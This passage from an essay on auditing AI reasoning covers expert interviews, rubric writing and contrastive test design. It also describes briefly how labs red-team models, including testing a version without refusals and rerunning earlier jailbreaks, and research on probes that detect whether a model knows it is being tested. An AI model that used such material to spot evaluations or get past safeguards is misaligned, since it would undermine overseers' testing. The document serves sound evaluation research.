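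Militello and colleagues collect such answers in what they call a cognitive demands table. Their version lists the difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use, and they encourage others to adapt the headings. For an audit, it helps to add what would change the expert's mind:

| Decision | Cue | Common error | What would change the decision |
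|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to repeat this step after a failure? | The step charges a card, and a lost connection leaves the result unknown | Approving the change because it handles errors | An ID that lets the bank ignore a repeated charge |
| Do the passing tests show that the change is safe? | The simulated bank never takes the money and then fails to reply | Treating passed tests as proof | A test in which the bank charges the card and the reply is lost |

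The auditor can use the last column to create a contrastive pair by writing two versions of the change, one with a payment ID that the bank recognises and one without. The model should approve only the first.

Each row should also record who supplied it, from which incident, and whether another expert agreed. Some cues need a note that they guide the expert's attention but are not evidence for a conclusion. If the reviewer had said that she reads newcomers' code more carefully, that would not be evidence that a particular change is unsafe, and a model that rejected code because of its author's name would be using the cue wrongly. The age condition in MYCIN's rule was the same kind of cue.

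### Thinking aloud, sorting and mapping

Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995), in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, group the methods into analyses of the tasks experts usually do, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal experts' reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Methods other than interviews can uncover knowledge that experts don't mention in conversation.

In a think-aloud protocol, the expert talks while solving a problem, and the researcher analyses the transcript. The transcript shows the order in which the expert uses knowledge, and can reveal whether people do what they say they do. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist identifying a rock names it near the start as Shap granite, a common teaching specimen, "just because everybody's seen" it, and then describes the crystals that would justify the answer. In an interview, the geologist might have mentioned only the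 crystals.

Talking while working is tiring, limits how many problems an expert can cover, and can disrupt the skill itself, as drivers find when they try to attend to everything they do. A second expert can provide the commentary instead, but may get the first expert's reasons wrong.

A concept map is a diagram of ideas joined by labelled links, such as "alcoholism → leads to → breathing in secretions". It shows how an expert thinks causes and categories fit together, which MYCIN's rules did not. Militello's team had found concept maps useful in earlier projects but left them out of ACTA. Some researchers found the method difficult to learn, and people who had missed the interview often could not understand the maps. A related method, laddering, builds a similar diagram with fixed questions, such as what two items have in common and what their key difference is.

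Interviewers use the repertory grid to find the dimensions along which an expert compares cases. The interviewer presents three cases and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The expert might say that two contracts "leave room to renegotiate" and the third does not. The expert then rates every case on that dimension, and the interviewer repeats the process with another three cases.

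Card sorting serves a similar purpose and can expose gaps, as Shadbolt's example shows. A geologist sorted cards with the names of 18 rocks seven times, each time by a different property, such as grain size, colour or density. Three of the rocks (dunite, lherzolite and peridotite) landed in the same pile every time, so the sorts had missed whatever the geologist uses to tell a dunite from a lherzolite. The results also listed rhyolite as both coarse-grained and formed at the surface, although rocks that cool at the surface are fine-grained. The geologist or a typist might have made the mistake, but it is easy to find in a table of the results. An auditor could check a list of cues for gaps by looking for pairs of cases that experts judge differently even though every listed cue is the same.

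### How well the methods work

Few studies have compared the methods directly. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, think-aloud protocols, card sorting and laddering in two fields, with eight experts in each. Thinking aloud was the least efficient, despite its popularity. Both fields involved classification, which suits sorting and laddering, so the ranking may not hold for decisions that unfold over time, such as running a lawsuit. An auditor who wants a list of cues should probably not begin with thinking aloud, but can still use it to check whether experts follow the cues they listed.

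Experts' preferences are a poor guide to how much knowledge a method will yield. Shadbolt reports that experts are often suspicious of sorting tasks and feel they are doing badly, yet these tasks yield as much knowledge as more natural methods and sometimes more. This is a reason to discount interviewees' good impression of the critical decision method, even though Klein and MacGregor, who developed it, count that impression in its favour.

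Militello and colleagues evaluated ACTA with 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the fields they would study. Everyone attended a two-hour introduction, and eleven of them also took a six-hour course in the three interviews. Each student led one interview and observed another, with either fire commanders or electronic warfare technicians, and then filled in a table and wrote teaching material. The results for the eleven trained students were as follows:

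| Measure | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries that concerned thinking, as opposed to facts or actions | 92% | 94% |
| Table content that only experienced staff would be likely to know | 95% | 90% |
| Learning objectives that an expert rated accurate | 92% | 54% |
| Changes to the training manual that an expert rated accurate | 89% | 65% |

After a day's training, beginners can evidently gather knowledge that goes beyond what is taught in the classroom. But in the more technical field, an expert rejected nearly half of the learning objectives the beginners wrote, partly because they had misused terminology. An auditor working in law or molecular biology should expect the same problem and have experts check the finished table.

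The evaluation does not show that the three interviews caused the good results. Students who had not taken the course and interviewed however they liked did about as well on most measures. The groups were small, and everyone had already learned to fill in the table during the two-hour introduction. Militello and colleagues suspect that some students used the table's headings to plan their questions. If so, knowing what to look for may matter as much as following the exact script.

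The largest gap is reliability, or whether different interviewers would find the same cues. Militello and colleagues wanted to compare the cues their students had found, but gave up on counting matches because raters would have had to guess too often whether entries such as "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" meant the same thing. All of the trained students recorded something about assessing the situation, but informal inspection suggested that most of their specific entries differed. Each student had heard only two experts, which may explain part of the difference. A second interviewer may therefore produce a different list. An auditor can test this by having two people interview separately and comparing their tables before writing any scenarios.

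The team also revised the interviews afterwards, replacing the request to "decompose this task into subtasks" with a question about what the expert does, reordering the questions in the knowledge audit, and dropping a question about alternatives that had confused the students. The published results come from the interviews before these changes. Militello and colleagues suspect that ACTA gathers more superficial information than the critical decision method, though they did not compare the two.

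If training based on expert interviews improves performance, that is indirect evidence that the interviews find what matters. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026), a review of Militello's own career, describes a course for paediatricians on recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The course drew on incidents experts had described in interviews, and Militello reports that it improved both recognition and patients' outcomes. This supports using such interviews, but it cannot show that they captured every cue, because a course can help doctors by teaching them just a few signs they had been missing.

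### Letting a language model run the interview

In 1997, Militello and colleagues asked whether software could take over parts of the interviewer's work, and whether experts could one day interview themselves. A language model can now ask the probe questions, follow up on the answers and draft the table, which would make it much cheaper to interview more experts. But the model might supply the knowledge itself instead of drawing it from the expert.

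Burton and colleagues took people who knew nothing about a field and put them through the same elicitation methods used with experts. These people constructed plausible sets of knowledge from common sense alone, so a convincing table doesn't prove that an expert contributed anything to it. A language model has also been trained on textbooks, so it could fill gaps in a transcript with standard cues that the expert never mentioned. The model under audit may share those cues.

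Leading questions from the interviewing model are another risk. A reviewer asked whether she was worried about double charging may agree out of politeness or because the suggestion sounds right. Summaries can also lose information by replacing an odd but informative remark with a familiar phrase. "It never takes the money and then goes quiet" could easily become "insufficient test coverage", and the auditor would no longer know which scenario to write.

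Burton's experiment suggests a safeguard. Before the interviews, the auditor asks a language model to fill in the table without any transcripts, and afterwards compares the result with the experts' version. Cues in both versions may still be correct, but the auditor should accept them only after finding where in the recording an expert raised them unprompted. Cues only in the experts' version are the clearest gain from the interviews, and the model under audit is less likely to have learned them from a textbook.

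## What expert red-teaming and rubric writing add

AI laboratories more often have experts work directly with the model than interview them about real cases from their past. Some experts do red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make the model fail. Others write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that people or programs use to grade the model's answers. The laboratories designed both methods to judge a model's outputs, so an auditor who wants to examine its reasoning has to adapt them.

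### How laboratories run red-teaming

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that staff first decide which risks matter most for a new model, then recruit people with relevant expertise. They prioritized areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. Each area comes with starting questions, such as whether the model invents legal citations, and the outside experts help revise them.

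What experts can learn also depends on which version of the model they test. They can test an early version without safeguards to find out what the model is capable of, though their findings may be out of date by the time of release. If they test the finished product instead, they see what users will meet, but only once people are already using it. In either case, the experts type inputs and read outputs. Ahmad and colleagues mention that deeper access might help interpretability research, but consider ordinary access enough for assessing the risks of a release.

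The briefing covers the model's known abilities, its safeguards and how to record results. Experts looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those testing for a known risk get a specific topic, a description of who might cause what harm, and a fixed format for their findings. An ordinary chat window suits open-ended testing, but a screen that shows several answers side by side with set questions gives more comparable data.

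Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a structured exercise on biological and chemical risks. Specialists mostly worked with a version trained without the usual refusals, since refusals would hide what the model can do. They then scored the results on two scales. The first runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide), and the second rates the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the three had different standards or had asked for different things. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's conclusion about novel weapons depends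 too heavily on a few people's subjective judgments.

Laboratories save experts' time by turning their findings into repeatable tests. When red-teamers found gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many prompts similar to the ones they had used. A classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work.

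### Why a wrong answer helps experts explain themselves

D'Agapeyeff's experts stated new rules when they watched his programs make mistakes, and people who review language models do much the same. When an answer ignores a cue that an expert uses without thinking, it looks wrong to the expert, who then has something specific to object to.

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) collected such objections when they showed experts how a language model had graded other models' explanations. On a politeness task, the grader gave full marks to the claim that "we" conveys solidarity. The experts gave it only partial credit because this "we" referred to an institution rather than a shared identity. On an astronomy task, the grader accepted fading light at all wavelengths as support for a Type Ia supernova, one kind of exploding star. The experts pointed out that short-lived events in the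 sky generally fade like that. Few people would mention the institutional "we" if asked how they judge politeness. But the researchers did not count how many of these distinctions the experts would have named without a mistake to react to, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Experts must know enough about the subject to challenge a model's answers. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and revised them readily when challenged, and that people who did not know how to challenge it carried its errors forward. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, specialists noticed that the model had not mentioned a trade-off between resistance genes. Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for expertise to grow, because testers need more knowledge to judge the outputs of more capable models.

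### What red-teaming leaves out

OpenAI's red-teamers typically record the prompt, the output, the type of problem and its severity, and notes on how they judged the severity or other useful context. The notes may mention a cue, but the format doesn't require one. An engineer can tell what to fix from "wrong dose, high risk", but an auditor also needs to know whether the dose was wrong because of the patient's age, weight or kidney function, in order to know which of these to look for in the model's activations.

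Auditors would recover much of this by also asking the expert which fact in the case makes the answer wrong, and what change to the case would make the same answer right. The original case and the changed one make a contrastive pair.

Red-teamers look for failures, so they pass over correct answers no matter how many questions they ask. A biochemist who red-teamed AlphaFold 3 on the natural CDK2 protein would have seen ATP in the right place and moved on. Red-teamers also miss cues that the model handles well, so a list of cues based only on red-teaming would reflect the tested model's weaknesses as much as the experts' knowledge. It makes sense to interview experts first and then use red-teaming to extend the list.

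### Rubrics and HealthBench

Writing a rubric requires experts to state what a good answer contains, including things the model already gets right. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total for all the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive points available, and anything below zero counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested their company's medical assistant on it and give an example. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that continues despite treatment, and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The assistant's reply fared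 as follows:

| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of 25, so the reply scores zero. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The points therefore reflect how much physicians think each step matters, which a plain list of cues would not.

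But these four criteria describe the answer without identifying the facts that call for it, such as the falling blood pressure that makes the case an emergency. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating medical rubrics from official guidelines instead, objects that HealthBench's criteria were written and weighted without a transparent rationale. An audit can fix this by having whoever writes each criterion mark the sentence in the case that makes it necessary.

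Red-teaming and rubric writing have since partly merged. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026, and that their feedback becomes rubrics. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) contains 525 harder tasks drawn from clinicians' work. About a third of the tasks came from physicians trying to make models fail. According to OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, another checked them independently, and a final stage resolved ambiguities.

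Soskin Hicks and colleagues also had physicians answer the tasks, each in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives their score as 43.7 out of 100, against 59.0 for the best AI system at launch. The physicians were presumably reasoning like specialists, so a low rubric score is weak evidence that a model is not reasoning like one. Physicians may leave out points they consider obvious, or write less than the rubric writers hoped for.

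Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments and found a split in 22.5% of cases, usually with only two physicians judging each. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Another 81.8% came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases or from inconsistency, which the data cannot separate. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Auditors can therefore avoid some disputes by putting all the relevant facts into a scenario, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. They will still need several experts to judge borderline answers.

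### Scoring explanations with T-FIX

Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation, so a new case needs a new rubric. For T-FIX, Havaldar and colleagues wanted criteria that would work for every case of a task. T-FIX covers seven datasets: maps of matter in the universe, supernovae, politeness, emotion, gallbladder surgery, cardiac arrest and sepsis. Ten experts took part, five from medicine, three from cosmology and two from psychology. To save the experts' time, the researchers first had OpenAI's o3 deep research tool search the literature and draft a list of criteria with citations. The experts then removed errors, added what was missing and revised the list until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely.

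A language model, GPT-5-mini, then does the grading. It splits an explanation into single claims, sets aside those that the case does not support or that do not help explain the prediction, and groups the rest by the criterion they concern. Each group gets 1 if it fully captures its criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it does not. A claim takes the highest mark of any group it belongs to, and a claim in no group gets 0. For an explanation with *n* claims and marks *a*₁ to *a*ₙ:

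T-FIX score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model explains a sepsis warning with four claims, scored here in parentheses. The patient is 72 (1), has a fever (0.5, because the criterion requires at least two abnormal signs), seems anxious (0) and is at high risk (0, because this only repeats the prediction). The explanation's score is the average, 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. An explanation that mentioned only the patient's age would score 1. The formula penalises irrelevant claims but not omissions, so an auditor who cares about missing cues has to count them separately.

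Havaldar and colleagues tested six models on 100 examples from each dataset. When simply asked for an answer and an explanation, the models scored from 0.87 to 0.92 for emotion but only from 0.36 to 0.56 for sepsis. Asking them to reason step by step, question themselves or divide up the problem generally did not help. The criteria may explain part of the gap, since some medical criteria combine several signs and experts objected when the grader judged those signs separately.

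For most tasks, higher T-FIX scores did not go with more accurate answers. Havaldar and colleagues infer that leading models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. Their evidence cannot support this, because T-FIX grades written explanations without examining the model's internals, and those explanations may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

The grading seems reasonably sound. The experts largely agreed with the marks they reviewed. In a separate check, doctoral students on the research team rated the marks 92% accurate, though pairs of students agreed only moderately after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

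### Whether a machine-written draft anchors the experts

People who revise a draft tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If that happened in T-FIX, some of the "expert" criteria are what o3 found in the literature. No group of experts wrote a list without a draft for comparison, so the evidence for anchoring is indirect.

The experts found some problems only after approving the criteria and seeing them in use. The cardiology reviewers found a category that treated 30 as an advanced age. The surgical reviewers noted that one listed landmark, a lymph node, is not visible in every case. The sepsis criteria rely on published scoring systems, which a literature search would return. The sepsis reviewers later stressed that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than these systems, though they might have listed the same ones without a draft to work from, because experts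 often give textbook answers.

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, observed developers at a university building a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers drafted grading criteria from online guides to best practice, then asked teaching experts to improve them in three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts clarified wording and adjusted scales but made no major changes. Szymanski and colleagues attribute this to the experts being unable to change a criterion and immediately see how the automated grader's scores changed. It could also be that the experts anchored on the draft, had too little time, or were given a draft that was already good.

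Given this uncertainty, it is safer for experts to write their own list first and then read the machine's draft for anything they may have forgotten, though this takes more of their time. The instructions for extending T-FIX to a new field instead start with the machine's draft and make the expert's check optional. Without that check, the score would measure how well one model's explanations match what another model found in the literature.

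### Experts' motivation, trust and time

Szymanski joined the chatbot team for 12 weeks in 2025, observed its work for about 71 hours and interviewed both developers and experts. The study covers one small team at one university, but it shows how ordinary pressures dilute expert knowledge. The developers first wanted to record real consultations with teachers, but dropped the plan because recording might have damaged the trust those meetings depend on. Four staged conversations produced too little material. The developers then built a program that simulated a teacher, and 18 paid experts typed replies to it, producing over 130 dialogues. That was still too few to train the chatbot, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them.

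The developers also took over grading, because experts found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify a mark on every criterion. The developers were confident that they had learned how an expert would judge. They also used a language model as a grader, but its scores could change when they reworded its instructions.

Experts found the typing tiring as well. One expert could manage only two or three dialogues at a time before the problems began to repeat, and thought speaking would hold attention longer. In the workshops, several lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria for judging it. One asked to see the criteria in advance so there would be time to connect them with real work. An auditor could send cases ahead, keep sessions short and let experts talk instead of type.

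The experts took part because they were curious about AI, had time, were paid and, above all, trusted colleagues at their own university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. One mentioned giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. A company auditing its own model may therefore learn less from the same people, because they have reason to withhold their best cues if these could become training data. Promising not to train on the cues would also benefit the auditor, since a model trained on them could learn to cite them without using them.

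## Turning expert knowledge into test scenarios

Once auditors have a table of cues, they have to write test cases that show whether a model uses a cue or gets the same answers some other way. To do this, they work out what the other way might be and choose cases where it would lead to a different answer than the cue, as with the altered CDK2 pocket.

### From one row of the table to a prediction

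Suppose a security reviewer is checking a change to an online shop. She asks whether untrusted data reach a database query, and the cue is the path from the search box to the query. If the program copies a visitor's search text straight into the query, an attacker can type database commands instead of a product name and read other customers' records.

Next, the auditor names a shortcut that the model might use instead. Programmers often give risky values names such as `unsafe_input`, so a model could learn to flag alarming names without working out where the data go. The auditor can look for shortcuts in the cue table's column of common errors, because a model may make the same mistakes as a novice. A deliberately crude model, like the one in the tribunal study whose only input was 200 telltale phrases, can also reveal shortcuts.

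The naming shortcut is realistic. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed the variables and functions in programs without changing what the programs did. Models generally did worse when the new names were placeholders such as `var0`, or when they came from an unrelated program, which the models then often described instead. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) reports a small check on ten security flaws that models had repaired correctly. When local variables were renamed, the repairs failed in 40–70% of cases. In one case, changing `plenbytes` to `nbytes` was enough to make the repair fail.

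The auditor then writes down what each way of working would produce, both in the model's answers and in its internals:

| Scenario or measurement | If the model traces the data | If the model relies on names |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text reaches the query under a neutral name | Answers "unsafe" | Answers "safe" |
| Fixed text reaches the query under an alarming name | Answers "safe" | Answers "unsafe" |
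| Score of a probe for "unsafe" | Changes with the path | Changes with the names |

Doing this before running the test matters because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. It also identifies cases that cannot show which method the model uses. For example, when typed text reaches the query under an alarming name, both methods give the answer "unsafe". A few such cases are still worth including to check that the model can do the task at all.

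### Pairs that differ in one cue

The simplest way to separate cue from shortcut is a contrastive pair. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made the method popular in language research with *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They had the people who knew ten datasets best edit test items slightly so that the correct answer changed, for instance by changing "two dogs" to "two cats" in a caption for a photograph of dogs. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. For many of the datasets, producing roughly 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work.

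Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing test items, because the items would reflect that model's quirks. They also count a set of related items as correct only if the model gets every item right. If each pair has one safe and one unsafe item, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets half the items right but no complete pairs.

In law, *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,478 pairs built from Chinese criminal cases, covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, and the other version changes one decisive condition so that they no longer do. The condition may concern what the defendant did, whether the act was unlawful or whether the defendant was to blame. The researchers first removed phrases that gave away the outcome. They also kept all versions of a case in either the training data or the test data,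 because a probe could otherwise do well on a test case by matching it to a case in its training data.

Matched pairs are also useful for examining a model's internal activations. Because the two cases are nearly identical, subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves mostly the effect of the legal condition. Wang and colleagues averaged these differences over pairs that the model Qwen3-8B had judged correctly. When they added this average to the model's activations on cases where it had wrongly found the charge established, it became less inclined to convict. But changes large enough to correct the verdict also weakened the model's correct verdict on the matching case, a side effect that would have gone unnoticed without that case.

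Changing a cue is informative only if it also changes the correct answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), researchers gave models the facts of a human rights case and asked whether they showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life) or, in a second version, Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). A model that ignores the article will give the same answer both times, but so may a careful lawyer, because the facts may show a violation of both articles or neither. The researchers therefore treat cases where the correct answers differ as the cleaner test.

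Failing such a test shows that a model has drawn the line in the wrong place. Passing is weaker evidence because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, nobody can write every case close to the original, so the model may still be wrong about cases the pairs don't cover.

### Crossing the cue with the shortcut

A crossed design varies the cue and the shortcut independently, so that every combination occurs. In the invented example, the auditor writes four versions of each program, all containing text that a visitor typed and text that the programmer fixed in advance. In the two unsafe versions, the typed text goes into the query and the fixed text into the page's heading. The two safe versions swap them, which keeps the length and most of the wording the same. Within each pair, the value in the query has an alarming name in one version and a neutral name in the other.

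Suppose a probe for "unsafe" gives these mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Alarming names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: typed text reaches the query | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Safe: fixed text reaches the query | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The effect of the data flow is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of naming is the average difference between the columns:

Data flow = [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.55 − 0.20)] / 2 = 0.325

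Naming = [(0.90 − 0.55) + (0.60 − 0.20)] / 2 = 0.375

The probe responds to both the danger of a program and its names, and slightly more to the names. An auditor who had tested only unsafe programs with alarming names and safe programs with neutral ones would have seen scores of 0.90 and 0.20 and thought the probe excellent. That 0.70 gap is the sum of the two effects. The auditor would have missed that a safe program with alarming names (0.60) scores higher than an unsafe one with neutral names (0.55).

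The separate differences matter as well as their averages. Here the data flow makes a difference of 0.30 under alarming names and 0.35 under neutral ones, so the average of 0.325 describes both. If the differences had been 0.05 and 0.60, the average would have been the same, but the probe would have barely responded to the data flow when the names were alarming.

The difference between 0.375 and 0.325 could be due to chance, depending on how many programs the auditor used and how much they vary. Fifty programs in four versions each make 200 scenarios but only 50 independent comparisons, so the auditor should calculate both effects for each program and report the spread. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

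Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to study probes that detect whether a model "knows" it is being tested. Researchers had trained such probes using benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary chat requests as examples of real use. Many benchmark questions are multiple-choice and chat requests are not, so a probe could tell them apart by format alone. When Devbunova rewrote chat requests in benchmark formats, a probe trained in the usual way on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format misclassified 7.2%.

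The model was the same in both cases, so the first probe's mistakes came from its training examples. The naming effect in the invented example could have the same cause. If the auditor trained the probe on ordinary code, where dangerous code tends to have alarming names, the probe may have learned to detect the names even if the model's answer depends on tracing the data. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany a concept.

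Crossing removes only the shortcuts the auditor thought of. Both groups of real requests in Devbunova's data came from the same collection of chats, so the second probe might have learned to recognise the subjects people chat about rather than the purpose of the prompt.

### Changes that should not matter

A model may change its answer after an edit simply because the text is different. To rule this out, the auditor also needs irrelevant-change controls, which alter about as much of the text but leave the right answer unchanged. *LexFlip* (2026) changed the meaning of French legal sentences with single-word edits, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), to see whether automatic measures of legal meaning would detect the change. The paper acknowledges that such an edit isolates meaning only in comparison with a paraphrase that preserves it, which the study did not include.

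*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) used both kinds of edit to test an AI agent that answers questions from documents. The agent kept its answer after 92% of paraphrases. When an edit changed what the evidence supported, such as by deleting the passage that gave a founder's birthplace, the agent responded correctly 69% of the time. Either figure alone would be misleading. For example, a model that never changes its answer would score 100% on the paraphrases.

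The test cases also need to control for length. A case often stops supporting a charge because a fact has been removed, which also shortens the text. Wang and colleagues therefore added cases from which they had removed only inessential facts, so the charge still holds. A model that treats a short description as weak evidence will wrongly reject the charge in these cases.

A change that seems irrelevant to a case may matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) altered patients' gender, the tone of the text and its format, and compared how clinicians and models responded. In one change, two AI agents turned a case description into a doctor-patient conversation, which the paper acknowledges might hide some clinical information. If clinicians as well as models change their advice after such an edit, the scenario is flawed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) likewise uses physicians' answers to altered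 cases as the standard for judging models.

### Cases where the usual rule fails

In all these designs the cue itself is reliable. An auditor also needs cases where following the usual pattern gives the wrong answer, because experts differ from novices most in those. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The first story in each pair is a typical case. The second keeps most of it but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from its closest rival, so the diagnosis changes while the story still resembles the original disease. Their main measure is the bias trap rate:

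Bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the first diagnosis both times / pairs where it diagnoses the first story correctly

Dividing by the second number excludes diseases that the model could not diagnose in the first place, since failing on those would show a lack of knowledge rather than a habit.

The database example needs exceptions too. Suppose the visitor types a page number and the program converts it to a whole number before putting it into the query. The query still contains untrusted data, but a whole number cannot carry an attacker's commands, so a good reviewer would approve the change. A model that had learned "typed text in a query is unsafe" as a fixed rule would reject it, despite passing every scenario in the crossed design. As with tetracycline for children, the expected answer should come from experts who have seen that exact case.

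### Agreeing on the answer key

A plausible expected answer can still be wrong. To illustrate the proposed auditing pipeline, Barez imagines a patient with a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the proposed system flags that it overlooked jet lag. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness, and a doctor would be more likely to worry about a blood clot in the lungs, since long flights raise that risk. An auditor who used this example as a test scenario would mark the model down for overlooking jet lag rather than a clot.

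To catch such errors, at least two experts should label each scenario without seeing the intended answer or each other's labels. They should record both their answer and the fact that decides the case. For a contrastive pair, they should also say whether anything else important changed between the versions.

The auditor then measures how well the experts agree. The plain percentage is misleading, because two people who call nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Kappa corrects for this:

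κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often people use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort rubric criteria by type. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43.

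Experts find it harder to agree on reasoning than on answers. For *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder et al., 2025), fifteen experts labeled 300 solutions that language models had written to engineering problems, with three experts labeling each solution. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.966 on whether the final answer was right, 0.880 on whether the solution had reached the required intermediate results, and 0.781 on whether each step was correct. These problems are calculations with definite answers, so experts in law or medicine will probably agree less. The answer key for an audit of reasoning is therefore less certain than the key for a test of answers, and auditors should report expert agreement on the reasoning separately.

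Some of the disagreement probably arose because individual experts were inconsistent. When each expert relabelled seven of the solutions without seeing their earlier labels, their two sets of labels agreed at only 0.828, not much higher than the agreement between different experts. Gull and colleagues also asked experts for a written reason for every step they marked incorrect, and had experts judge the 255 disputed steps again without knowing who had given which label, a stage called adjudication. Adjudication produces a usable answer key, but the auditor should keep the original labels and calculate kappa from them, since experts will agree more once they have settled their differences.

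Kappa can also be low when raters agree often. In another part of the study, three electrical engineers approved or rejected 30 problem templates, and only 5 of their 90 decisions were rejections. Any two of them agreed about 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.365 because, with so few rejections, they would have agreed 90% of the time by chance. The auditor should therefore report the percentage agreement too. A crossed design largely avoids this problem because half of its scenarios are safe and half are unsafe.

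Some disagreement will remain after adjudication because the experts genuinely differ on the case. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on borderline abnormal cells. Scoring such cases against a single answer would penalise a model for giving an answer that about half the profession shares. Bean and colleagues recommend measures that preserve variation in subjective labels. If three of five reviewers call a program unsafe, the auditor can record "3 of 5", leave the case out of the pass rate and use it to see whether the model is also less certain on that case. It is worth first checking whether the scenario lacks a fact that would settle the disagreement, as some HealthBench conversations did.

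### Scenarios written by language models

Most experts don't have time to write hundreds of scenarios, so researchers increasingly have language models write them. Bean and colleagues found that 31% of the benchmarks they reviewed contained machine-written items. Models also wrote the pairs in *PROSE* and *MedEinst*, and experts inspected a sample of them.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the 5,383 pairs in *MedEinst* and found 96.1% of them valid. Chen and colleagues corrected or removed the invalid ones, but if the unchecked pairs have the same error rate, about 150 faulty pairs remain. That may be acceptable in a benchmark that compares models by their average scores, but it is riskier in an audit that draws conclusions about one cue from a few dozen pairs. The auditor should have experts check a separate sample for each cue, or every scenario if there are only a few hundred.

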